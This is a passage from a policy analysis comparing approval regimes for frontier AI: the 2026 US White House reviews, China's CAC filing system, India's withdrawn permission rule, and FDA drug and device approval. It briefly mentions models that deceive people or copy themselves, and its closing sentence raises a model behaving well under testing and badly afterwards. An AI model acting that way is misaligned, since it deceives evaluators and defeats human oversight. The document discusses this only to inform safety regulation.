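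More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that governing such an important technology without accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The White House had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who could read it.

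There may be good reasons to keep parts of the document secret. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which abilities officials worry about most. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish its deadlines, its definitions and the name of the official who makes the decision. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private.

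The secrecy also makes later releases hard to follow. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But the executive order doesn't require anyone to announce a review or its result, so the public may hear about one only if the company or an official mentions it.

### What a company risked by refusing

Critics with different politics say the reviews amount to de facto licensing. They include Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, which published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary approval system. Whether these critics or the White House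 are right depends largely on what would have happened to a company that refused to take part.

Anthropic may have been such a company. Sacks said officials first asked it to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and that it refused. Anthropic didn't mention such a request in its statement of 12 June, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a fault. If Sacks was right, refusing an informal request led to a compulsory withdrawal within three days of the launch. If he was wrong, the Commerce Department acted without giving Anthropic a chance to cooperate, which would be at least as worrying for the next developer.

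OpenAI received its request about two weeks later. Neither Axios nor Fortune reported that anyone threatened the company. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so some cooperation would probably have happened anyway. But OpenAI knew that the department could send it the same kind of letter, with immediate effect.

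The legal weakness of such a letter would have been little help to OpenAI. It could have sued, with the model unavailable to most customers in the meantime, or kept serving foreigners and risked prosecution, because wilfully breaking export controls is a crime. The export statute also exempts the department's decisions from most of the court review that government agencies ordinarily face. A company might eventually win such a case, but by then the model would probably have lost much of its value.

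Ball explains that even a short delay is expensive because developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, a nineteen-day withdrawal uses up about 16% of it, and a thirteen-day delay about 11%. Refusing a request for a two-week delay risks a much longer one, so it was sensible for OpenAI to agree even if it thought the government had no right to insist.

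The White House is right about the executive order, which lets a developer decline a review. But its reply doesn't fit the case of Anthropic, which needed a licence under the June directive and received written permission from Lutnick for its partners to use Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 is a harder case because OpenAI could lawfully have launched it to everyone on 26 June, but would have risked the Commerce Department treating it as it had just treated Anthropic. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for that situation, at least for models as capable as Mythos.

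The evidence for a permanent system of this kind is weaker. Ball predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had some safety standard, but the government let both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 go on general sale weeks before it finished the framework. Two interventions in one month could also be an improvised reaction to a sudden jump in hacking abilities. The best evidence for the White House's account would be a developer that declined a review, released a model as capable as Mythos and faced no reprisal.

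### What the reviews mean for an entrant

Calder would struggle to prepare for a review. It can read SB 53 and work out its duties in an afternoon, but it would need an invitation to read the White House framework. The companies at the August briefing met the officials in charge and could ask them questions. This gave them only a limited advantage, because they did not get clear definitions either. Semafor reported industry concern that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Smaller laboratories also told Fortune they feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have the government's approval.

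Ball wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to satisfy officials. He added that senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the spring. A large laboratory can cope with vague demands by offering more tests, staff and meetings until officials are satisfied. If Calder sent five of its sixty employees to Washington, it would lose a twelfth of its workforce for two weeks, and it could not easily match Anthropic's offer of computing power.

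Officials would also have no deadline to decide, and Calder could not appeal if they objected. A stop order under the FRONTIER Act would at least come with a hearing and a time limit. When Fable 5 was unavailable in June, Anthropic could redirect customers to its other models, but Calder has no other model, and its investors might not wait for an order to end.

The administration also appears to have treated similar models differently. On 22 June, while Mythos 5 was still under export controls, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Officials did not publicly object to the release. Public availability wouldn't explain the controls on Mythos 5, which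 only a small group of organisations could use, though officials might have worried more about Fable 5 because it was on sale to the general public.

Officials might have had a technical reason for the difference that they did not share, or it might have reflected the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Without published criteria, a company would find such favouritism very hard to prove. Incumbents face this risk too, but they can hire lobbyists and repair a bad relationship with the White House more easily than new developers can.

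The known interventions restricted two market leaders and may have helped their smaller competitors. Anthropic could not sell its best public model for nineteen days, and OpenAI could offer its own only to selected customers for thirteen. During that time, a rival with a slightly weaker model could sell to anyone. A source told Axios that officials were concerned with models of GPT-5.6's calibre, and the executive order also selects models by ability. A start-up well behind the frontier would probably never need a review, but it would have duties under a law based on computing power if its training run was large enough.

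The framework excludes open-weight developers, which gives them a further advantage. Calder could avoid the review by publishing its weights, but it would then have to make money from something other than exclusive access to the model. This is an odd incentive for a security policy to create, because a developer cannot undo an open release.

The reviews therefore do little to stop a company from entering the market with an ordinary model. They become a barrier when a newcomer builds a closed model good enough to challenge the leaders. The newcomer must satisfy officials whose criteria it may never have seen, while the leaders have already been through the process.

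## China's approval of AI services and India's withdrawn permission rule

Since 2023 China has required companies to get official clearance for AI services they offer to the public, and by the end of October 2026 its regulator had cleared 1,245 services. The Chinese authorities publish much of what they test, whereas the White House shared its review framework only with participating companies. India announced a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

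### Which services need clearance

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, through an app or a programming interface. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures set no computing threshold, so a ten-person firm with a small chatbot may need clearance, while a laboratory that trains a very large model only for internal use does not.

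Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, officials generally read this phrase to cover every public chatbot and image generator, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

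Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise in 2024 described two filing systems running side by side. The older one is easy. Under a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 cites, companies file within ten working days after launch. Under the newer system, for generative AI, officials test the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds. Scholars have disagreed about how strictly AI services are treated. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms merely had to register their assessments with local officials, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, as a licensing authority would. Sheehan seems to be right about the newer system.

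### What a company submits and who decides

Suppose Calder were a Chinese company based in Guangzhou. Under the city government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, it would get a form from the provincial internet office and assess its own model. It would then submit a security assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It would also give officials two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off, so that they could see the model's unfiltered output.

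Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, Calder changes the model or the documents and submits them again. Once they are satisfied, the file goes to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which repeats the review and either issues a filing number or makes Calder start over. The Measures set no deadline for any of these steps and do not grant approval by default if officials fail to respond.

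Calder can at least prepare for the official review. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out how companies should assess themselves. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Both list 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical answers.

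The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. A model could therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, the minimum sample size in the 2024 document. The pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so the company's filters are supposed to catch the unacceptable answers.

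A model cannot pass by refusing everything. Under the 2024 document, if the company draws 300 questions that the model should refuse, the model must refuse at least 285. If the company draws 300 that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, the model may refuse no more than 15. The company must also discard any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

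These numbers give an applicant a target that American developers did not have in June 2026. But officials also run their own unpublished checks, which the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed focus on content.

Companies that take the test helped write it. The drafters of the 2025 standard included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, and younger companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. A regulator that relies on industry for its standards risks capture, but here at least some of the entrants took part in the drafting.

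### The lighter route, and how long both take

A company that builds a product on a model already on the CAC's list can use a simpler procedure called registration. If Calder sold a homework helper that sent every question to DeepSeek's filed model, it would register the helper with its local internet office without having to submit a security assessment report. Calder would have to show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

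Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, analysed more than 6,000 registry records and, in *China's AI Landscape*, puts the usual time at two to five months for a full filing and two to three months for a registration. To start selling on 1 March, Calder would have to submit its finished model between the beginning of October and the beginning of January. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported from a Beijing government press conference that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the city's average filing time to two months.

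Companies usually do not file again when they update a model. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry. The standard requires a company to reassess an important update itself, but officials do not normally delay the release. The system therefore works as pre-approval for a company's first model and more like a developer's licence afterwards. This avoids the problem, raised by Guha and colleagues, of deciding which revisions need a new application, but it also lets a much more capable successor reach the public without a new official test.

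It also puts the wait almost entirely on newcomers. Alibaba can release its next model the day it is ready, while a start-up with an equally good first model waits for months. That delay is a barrier to entry by McAfee and Mialon's definition, but hardly by Stigler's, because Alibaba also had to file once.

### More than a thousand filed services

The latest official figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

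| Running total at | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC cleared 238 services in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster, and 224 of the 955 came in September and October 2026. In 2024 one of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for riskier models. The agency evidently handles many more now, but the figures do not show whether it hired more examiners or reduced its scrutiny.

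These are counts of services and products, so they overstate the number of companies. Alibaba has several entries, and Qian also found universities, hospitals, state banks and Tesla in the records. Local governments also inflate the total by rewarding filings, some of which may exist mainly to collect the money. Dozens of cities pay a company between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (roughly $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, and Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025.

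Still, start-ups have entered and grown. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax have all filed models and compete with Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. Zhipu and MiniMax filed almost a year before most other start-ups and have since listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu was worth more than $6 billion when it applied to list. In July 2026 it raised about HK$31.4 billion (some $4 billion) by selling new shares, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

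### Delay, cost and refusal

Nobody can calculate a refusal rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it adjusts its model and tries again, but some may repeat this process for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed a filing. Some of the others were presumably waiting or had given up, but academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

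The best-documented delay is that of Apple, one of the richest companies in the world. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its devices, in the United States in October 2024. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported the Chinese clearance in July 2026, 21 months later, with Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's local partners. That clearance covered only iPhones. Other devices followed in November, and Apple planned its first consumer release for December, according to *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (EconoTimes, 2026). It isn't clear how much of this time Apple spent waiting for officials and how much it spent finding partners and adapting the product.

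Companies that skip the procedure risk having their products removed. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was taking down nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps for lacking permits required by existing rules (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree, though many may have had faults other than a missing number.

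The direct cost of the assessment looks modest. One person spending two minutes an item could check 4,000 samples of training data and 1,000 answers by hand in about a month. A company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly and employ people to monitor the service. All this would be a small expense for Zhipu, and a local reward might cover it for a much smaller firm.

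The uncertainty is probably more expensive. When Zhipu applied to list its shares, it warned investors about the burden of half a dozen or more sets of AI rules and said regulators might not always find it compliant, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes the filing as an entry threshold that investors check before putting money into an AI company. A start-up without a filing number may therefore struggle to raise the money it needs while it waits for one.

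### Open weights

The Measures regulate services and contain no rule on publishing a model's weights. On the most natural reading, DeepSeek needs no clearance to upload an open-weight model for anyone to download, and must file only when it offers the public in China a chatbot or programming interface that runs the model. By July 2026, people around the world had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to a ministry official cited in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

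The duty falls instead on whoever turns the weights into a public service, but guidance conflicts on which review they need. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies publish apps in China, says in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company running its own copy of a model needs the full filing. Qian counts unmodified copies of Chinese open models as deployments, which get the quicker review. For a start-up with a tight budget, the full filing could take several months longer.

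TC260's 2024 document required anyone building on another company's model to choose one that had completed a filing, which would have ruled out Meta's Llama unless someone had filed it. The model-safety section of the 2025 standard omits that requirement.

Controlling the service makes sense for a government worried about what its citizens read, because officials can switch a service off. It would do much less against an open-weight model that helps people make weapons, because officials can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

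### How far the Chinese case goes

Chinese start-ups have reached the frontier of a market where officials must approve a product first, which disproves the strongest claim against licensing, that such a rule makes this impossible. Their success does not show that approval is harmless, because several other policies were helping them at the same time.

Besides the rewards for filing, local governments offer AI companies subsidies. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) invites companies to apply for vouchers towards computing power, the use of other firms' models, and training data. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for some large models. The approval system also developed during a period, from 2022 to early 2025, when Beijing loosened its restrictions on technology companies to revive growth, according to the Carnegie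 Endowment (2025).

Protection from foreign competitors may matter even more. The Measures let the CAC arrange technical blocks against foreign services that break the rules, and in 2023 the app store removed apps that gave unofficial access to ChatGPT. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not have to compete for Chinese consumers with OpenAI, the strongest incumbent. A licensing law in the United States would not protect American start-ups in this way, because their main rivals would already hold licences.

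Chinese developers could also earn money while they waited for approval. Bit Wise suggests that some may concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in a six-month period when the CAC cleared only 240 services. These options may partly explain the gap, though most of the 55,000 probably never needed a filing of their own. An American rule that covered every release of a frontier model would give developers fewer ways to avoid it.

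The content of the test also limits the comparison. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that Chinese rules, unlike California's SB 53, focus on information control and data protection. TC260's document told providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to create biological weapons, but none of these is listed separately among the 31 risks. An examiner can quickly judge whether an answer insults a national hero, but judging whether a model gives real help with a pathogen takes specialists and perhaps laboratory work. Nobody would accept a pass mark that allowed a model to give such help one time in ten. An approval system for catastrophic risks would therefore probably be slower and more expensive than China's.

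### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model still under testing or unreliable, and to label such models as fallible. The platforms had 15 days to report what they had done. Ministers had been angry the week before about an answer Google's Gemini gave on whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

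Founders and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move. Pratik Desai, whose start-up KissanAI makes an assistant for farmers, wrote that he had been a fool to think he could bring generative AI to Indian agriculture. On 4 March the junior minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, posted on social media that the permission rule was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, but the advisory contained no such exemption. On 15 March, a fortnight after issuing the advisory, the ministry moved from licensing to disclosure by replacing it with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements and kept the labelling requirement.

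The two rules required much the same thing, official consent before the public could use a model, but an Indian start-up had no practical way to get it. India's advisory could have covered every language model, since all of them are unreliable to some degree. It specified no test, pass mark or application form, and set no deadline for a reply. Calder could budget for a five-month wait in Guangzhou, but in India it would not have known what to send to the ministry. Smaller developers faced a similar problem with the American reviews of 2026.

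China also changed its rule before enforcing it. The draft of April 2023 would have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls. According to The New York Times, this would have set Chinese developers back by months. The final text, issued three months later, applied those controls only to the output of services offered to the public. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the newspaper that influential technology companies have succeeded in getting such drafts changed. The Indian ministry, by contrast, heard the objections only after telling companies to comply.

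Better drafting probably explains only part of the difference. China's procedure was confusing in its first year, and Bit Wise's lawyers described rules that changed from month to month. But Chinese internet companies had long worked under censorship and had been filing algorithms since 2022, so a further check was a smaller change for them. They also had less freedom to campaign against it. Indian founders could attack their government's rule in public, and they were used to launching products without asking permission.

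## Drug and device approval, and the AI schemes modelled on it

Chinese officials mostly check the content of a model's answers, so their system is a poor guide to approving products for physical safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a longer record of doing that. It has controlled the sale of new drugs since 1938, and economists have measured how long first and later entrants waited for its decisions. The FDA usually approves the first drug of its kind faster than later ones, but takes longer to approve the first medical device of its kind.

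### How the FDA approves a drug

In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety, before selling it nationwide. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could go ahead. Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Since then, companies have had to prove that a drug is both safe and effective, and wait for the FDA to approve it.

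The FDA regulates a drug well before it goes on sale. A company first studies dosing and toxicity without human subjects. Before testing the drug on people, it must go through the Investigational New Drug process. Officials have up to 30 days to review the company's plan (FDA, *Step 3*).

The trials then grow in stages. According to Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), the first phase usually has 20 to 80 participants, and researchers look mainly for side effects. The second has up to a few hundred, and researchers look for evidence that the drug works. The third has as many as 3,000, and researchers test both safety and effectiveness. If the drug proves harmful early on, the company can stop before it exposes thousands of people. The company pays for all of this, and completing the trials does not entitle it to sell the drug.

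The company then sends the FDA the results, the proposed label and a full account of how it makes the drug. The agency's experts take six to ten months to decide, and they can ask for more data or inspect the company's records. Monitoring continues after approval, since some harms appear only when many more people use the drug. When a drug proves dangerous, the company usually withdraws it without an order, because it fears lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

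### The lighter route for devices

Medical devices came under the FDA's authority in 1976, and the agency sorts them into three classes by risk. According to *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, generally need a full approval backed by clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of getting a Class III device through the FDA was $75 million.

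Most Class II devices go through 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The process cost the surveyed companies $24 million on average and delayed their products by ten months. It is much easier for a company that improves an existing product than for one that invents a new kind. *Beyond the 510(k)* counts just under 3,000 clearances a year through 510(k), against just under 30 requests a year through De Novo, a separate route for moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

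The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, has criticised the 510(k) route as not enough to ensure safety. Small differences can add up over a long chain of devices, each resembling the one before. An AI regulator that copied this route could clear its queue quickly, but it would need a good measure of resemblance, because two models with similar designs can have very different abilities if one has had far more training.

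### Why the first drug is quick and the first device is slow

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 that the FDA eventually approved. The more treatments for a disease the FDA had already received, the longer it took to approve the next one. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of submission for its disease was associated with a 3.6-month longer wait. Stern estimates that being second rather than first adds little more than a week, so the disadvantage falls mainly on companies that arrive late in a crowded field.

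Carpenter and colleagues found that this pattern depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the company. That fits pressure from patients better than regulatory capture, in which industry pressure leads officials to protect the companies already in the market. People with an untreated disease campaign hard for the first drug, and have less reason to campaign for the fifth. The early company still gains, and in Carpenter and colleagues' model it does so even when the later drugs are better. Officials can therefore end up protecting incumbents without favouring any company.

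Stern compared drugs with high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The drugs are grouped by the condition they treat, and the devices by FDA "product code", which covers a set of close substitutes such as drug-coated stents.

| | Drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Products studied | 693 | 847 |
| Average time to approval | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average for the first product in a group | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
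| Effect of each later place in the order of entry | About 2% longer | About 1% shorter |

After adjusting for factors such as the company's experience with the FDA, Stern found that the first device in a group waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the first rival to apply once the first had been approved. Among later devices, the order of entry made no clear difference.

Patients want new devices too, so something must outweigh their pressure. Stern's explanation is that nobody knows what the first application should contain. Drug companies all complete much the same application, and nearly every drug enters the body in one of a few ways. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the FDA has no general template for testing them. The first company learns what officials want by submitting an application and answering their questions, and its rivals can then copy the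 result. In an extreme case, Acorn Cardiovascular thought in 2002 that its device for enlarged hearts was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

Stern also tested a simpler explanation, that officials need time to understand an unfamiliar technology. The test used heart devices, because the FDA sometimes puts a new version of a familiar device into a new product code. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984 and gave some redesigned ones new codes from 1997. The first device in a new code waited five to seven months longer, even after Stern accounted for whether the FDA already knew the technology. Novel technology had no detectable effect of its own, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of several months.

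Stern has more direct evidence on published instructions. After the FDA explained in writing how it would judge a type of device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. For drug-coated stents, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. The sample is small, with 15 devices after the instructions and 49 before, and reviewers had gained experience in the meantime. But the result suggests that a regulator can shorten the wait considerably without lowering its standard.

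The delay seems to influence which companies go first. In heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how Stern defined financial constraint. The first device in a group had the market to itself for 3.8 years on average, but a company needs enough money to survive until it can start selling.

Stern also examined the votes of more than 1,500 outside advisers at 110 FDA meetings, and found that those with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new device, though no more likely to vote for a new drug. Most of the difference came from votes for products that competed with the companies the advisers had ties to. Stern suggests that these advisers were helping to make approval easier for later applicants, which would make sense if the first approval determines what the others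 must submit.

Both studies of waiting times cover only products that won approval. A start-up that ran out of money during the approval process would not appear in either, so the figures probably understate how much the process discourages entry.

### What happened when the FDA asked for less

The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a lower class, which lets economists measure the effects of lighter regulation. Rogers compared types of device that the agency moved with similar types that it left alone, before and after each change. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by between 140% and 315%, and entry by companies that had never submitted a device rose by 600%. A move from Class II to Class I raised such entry by 72%. The largest gains in innovation came from small companies with little regulatory experience.

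The changes look smaller in absolute terms. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier draft, notes that the move from Class III to Class II added about 2.3 devices a year for each type, from a base of 0.5. Newcomers supplied roughly 30% of the extra devices.

Rogers also found that serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and fell after the second. The proposed reason is that companies whose devices moved to Class I could no longer defend themselves in court by saying they had met the FDA's requirements, so they took more care. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. Lawsuits would be a weaker substitute for approval of frontier models, because a company like Calder could never pay for a catastrophe.

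Fiedler doubts the safety result for another reason. The FDA's database of injuries expanded to include more kinds of report between 1991 and 1996, around the time that many devices moved to Class I, so the figures from before and after may not be comparable. He also warns that the Class III devices the FDA downgraded were very different from those it kept in Class III. This second criticism matters more for AI, because the study covers mature products such as soft contact lenses, whose faults doctors already understood, and offers little evidence about relaxing the rules for something new. It does support relaxing them once the faults are known, although the FDA took nearly a decade to do so for contact lenses.

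### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing the deployment of frontier models and "potentially the development". A deployment licence would resemble the FDA's final decision on a drug. A development licence would be closer to the permission a drug company needs before human trials, but officials would have no product to examine and could judge only Calder's forecasts and precautions.

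The case for licensing development depends on harms that can happen before a model is sold. Anderljung and colleagues note that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that models can spread quickly. If someone steals Calder's weights the week after training ends, a rule about sales comes too late to prevent the harm.

Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of deployment decisions, from unrestricted release, through release under safeguards, to no release. They would also have developers repeat the risk assessment when important new information emerges. A regulator could therefore let Calder serve a few vetted customers first and widen its permission later.

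### One model's path through *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* models its scheme mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs, and adds ideas from the FDA. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the scheme. Suppose Calder wants to train its model under this scheme and start selling it on 1 March of the following year. Training takes nearly eight months.

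In January, Calder meets the agency informally and reports how much computing power it plans to use. Any model above 10^26 operations goes through the full process. The agency can also require review of a somewhat smaller model if its design is unusual, so a company just below that threshold can't be sure of avoiding it.

Calder then applies for permission to train. It must describe the model, the data and its plans for selling the model, and show that its safety measures could handle a model somewhat more capable than it expects. Its data centre must be secure enough for a model of that value. A board of agency officials and independent experts reviews the application and decides how closely to supervise the project, based partly on the applicant's maturity and experience with the process. As a first-time applicant, Calder would probably get more scrutiny than a laboratory on its fifth model.

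The hardest part of the application may be the forecasts. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and Calder must predict how well each one will perform, within a stated margin. If its forecast is too high, it pays for security it doesn't need, and if it is too low, the board can pause the training. Calder therefore has good reason to be accurate, but a company with no earlier models has little evidence of its own to support a forecast, and the agency is unlikely to grant permission if it cannot verify the reasoning.

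Suppose permission arrives on 1 April. Calder tests each checkpoint, and inspectors visit to confirm that it is following the plan. The board could halt the run if the model already matched the best in the world in mid-June, a third of the way through, and Calder expected it to improve much further.

Meanwhile, the two sides write the rules for the final test. The agency leads on the list of requirements, called the certification basis, and Calder leads on the plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one. Aircraft makers work from similar lists, with entries as specific as a requirement that emergency lights keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32. If Calder found during training that its model could use the internet by itself, the agency might add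 a condition that the model obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

Writing the requirements during training saves months, but it also means that Calder commits to the cost of training before it knows exactly what the model must do to pass. Drug companies can't overlap the stages in this way because they use the results of one trial to design the next.

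Training ends in mid-November, less than fifteen weeks before the planned launch. Calder runs the experiments, and the agency checks the results against the list. Unlike the tests in S. 2938, these have a pass mark, and Calder can't sell the model until it meets every requirement. If it does, the agency issues a document that says where and how Calder may offer the model and how to keep it safe and secure afterwards.

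The agency could also order a recall. *Certified Safe* argues that any regulator with this power controls releases in practice and is therefore effectively an approval regulator. That seems too strong, because an agency has to prove its case to order a recall, while under approval the burden of proof is on Calder.

*Certified Safe*, which appeared in 2024, also relies heavily on the FAA's safety record, which it puts at only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes foreign airlines, so it omits the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An AI agency short of experts would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

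### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Part of the comparison holds up well. Frontier models, like drugs and aircraft, are developed in distinct stages at which officials can intervene. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the number of applications should be manageable at first. Developers also know much more about their products than the government does, so officials have good reason to require evidence from them.

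A drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, but a model's abilities can improve even if its developer changes nothing. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users get a model to work through a problem in steps. When researchers described the technique, all sufficiently capable models became better at reasoning almost at once, and an approval based on their old abilities would have been out of date. The computing threshold can also go out of date quickly. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

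Frontier AI also has no agreed test of safety. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and doctors largely know which outcomes to look for. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm. *Certified Safe* treats proof of safety as perhaps the most troubling challenge for its scheme, and it cites the 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* on the difficulty of writing such a list. Carson Ezell wrote that paper with Daniel Carpenter, who also led the study of early entrants in drug review.

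*Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and making the requirements more specific as officials learn. This would avoid false precision, but it would also recreate the conditions in which Stern's pioneers waited longest. Frontier models look more like devices than drugs in this respect, because the earliest applicants would have to work out, at their own expense, what the principles meant.

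Testing before approval can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients.) That is often good enough for a drug, which harms one patient at a time and can be withdrawn by doctors who stop prescribing it. A model that answers ten million questions a day and fails dangerously once in a million would do so ten times a day, and one of those answers might help someone to kill thousands of people.

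It helps that testers can ask a model far more questions than a drug company can recruit patients. But attackers choose their questions to defeat the safeguards, so an average failure rate can be badly misleading. Some researchers also worry that a model, unlike a drug, might behave well while its developers are testing it and badly afterwards.

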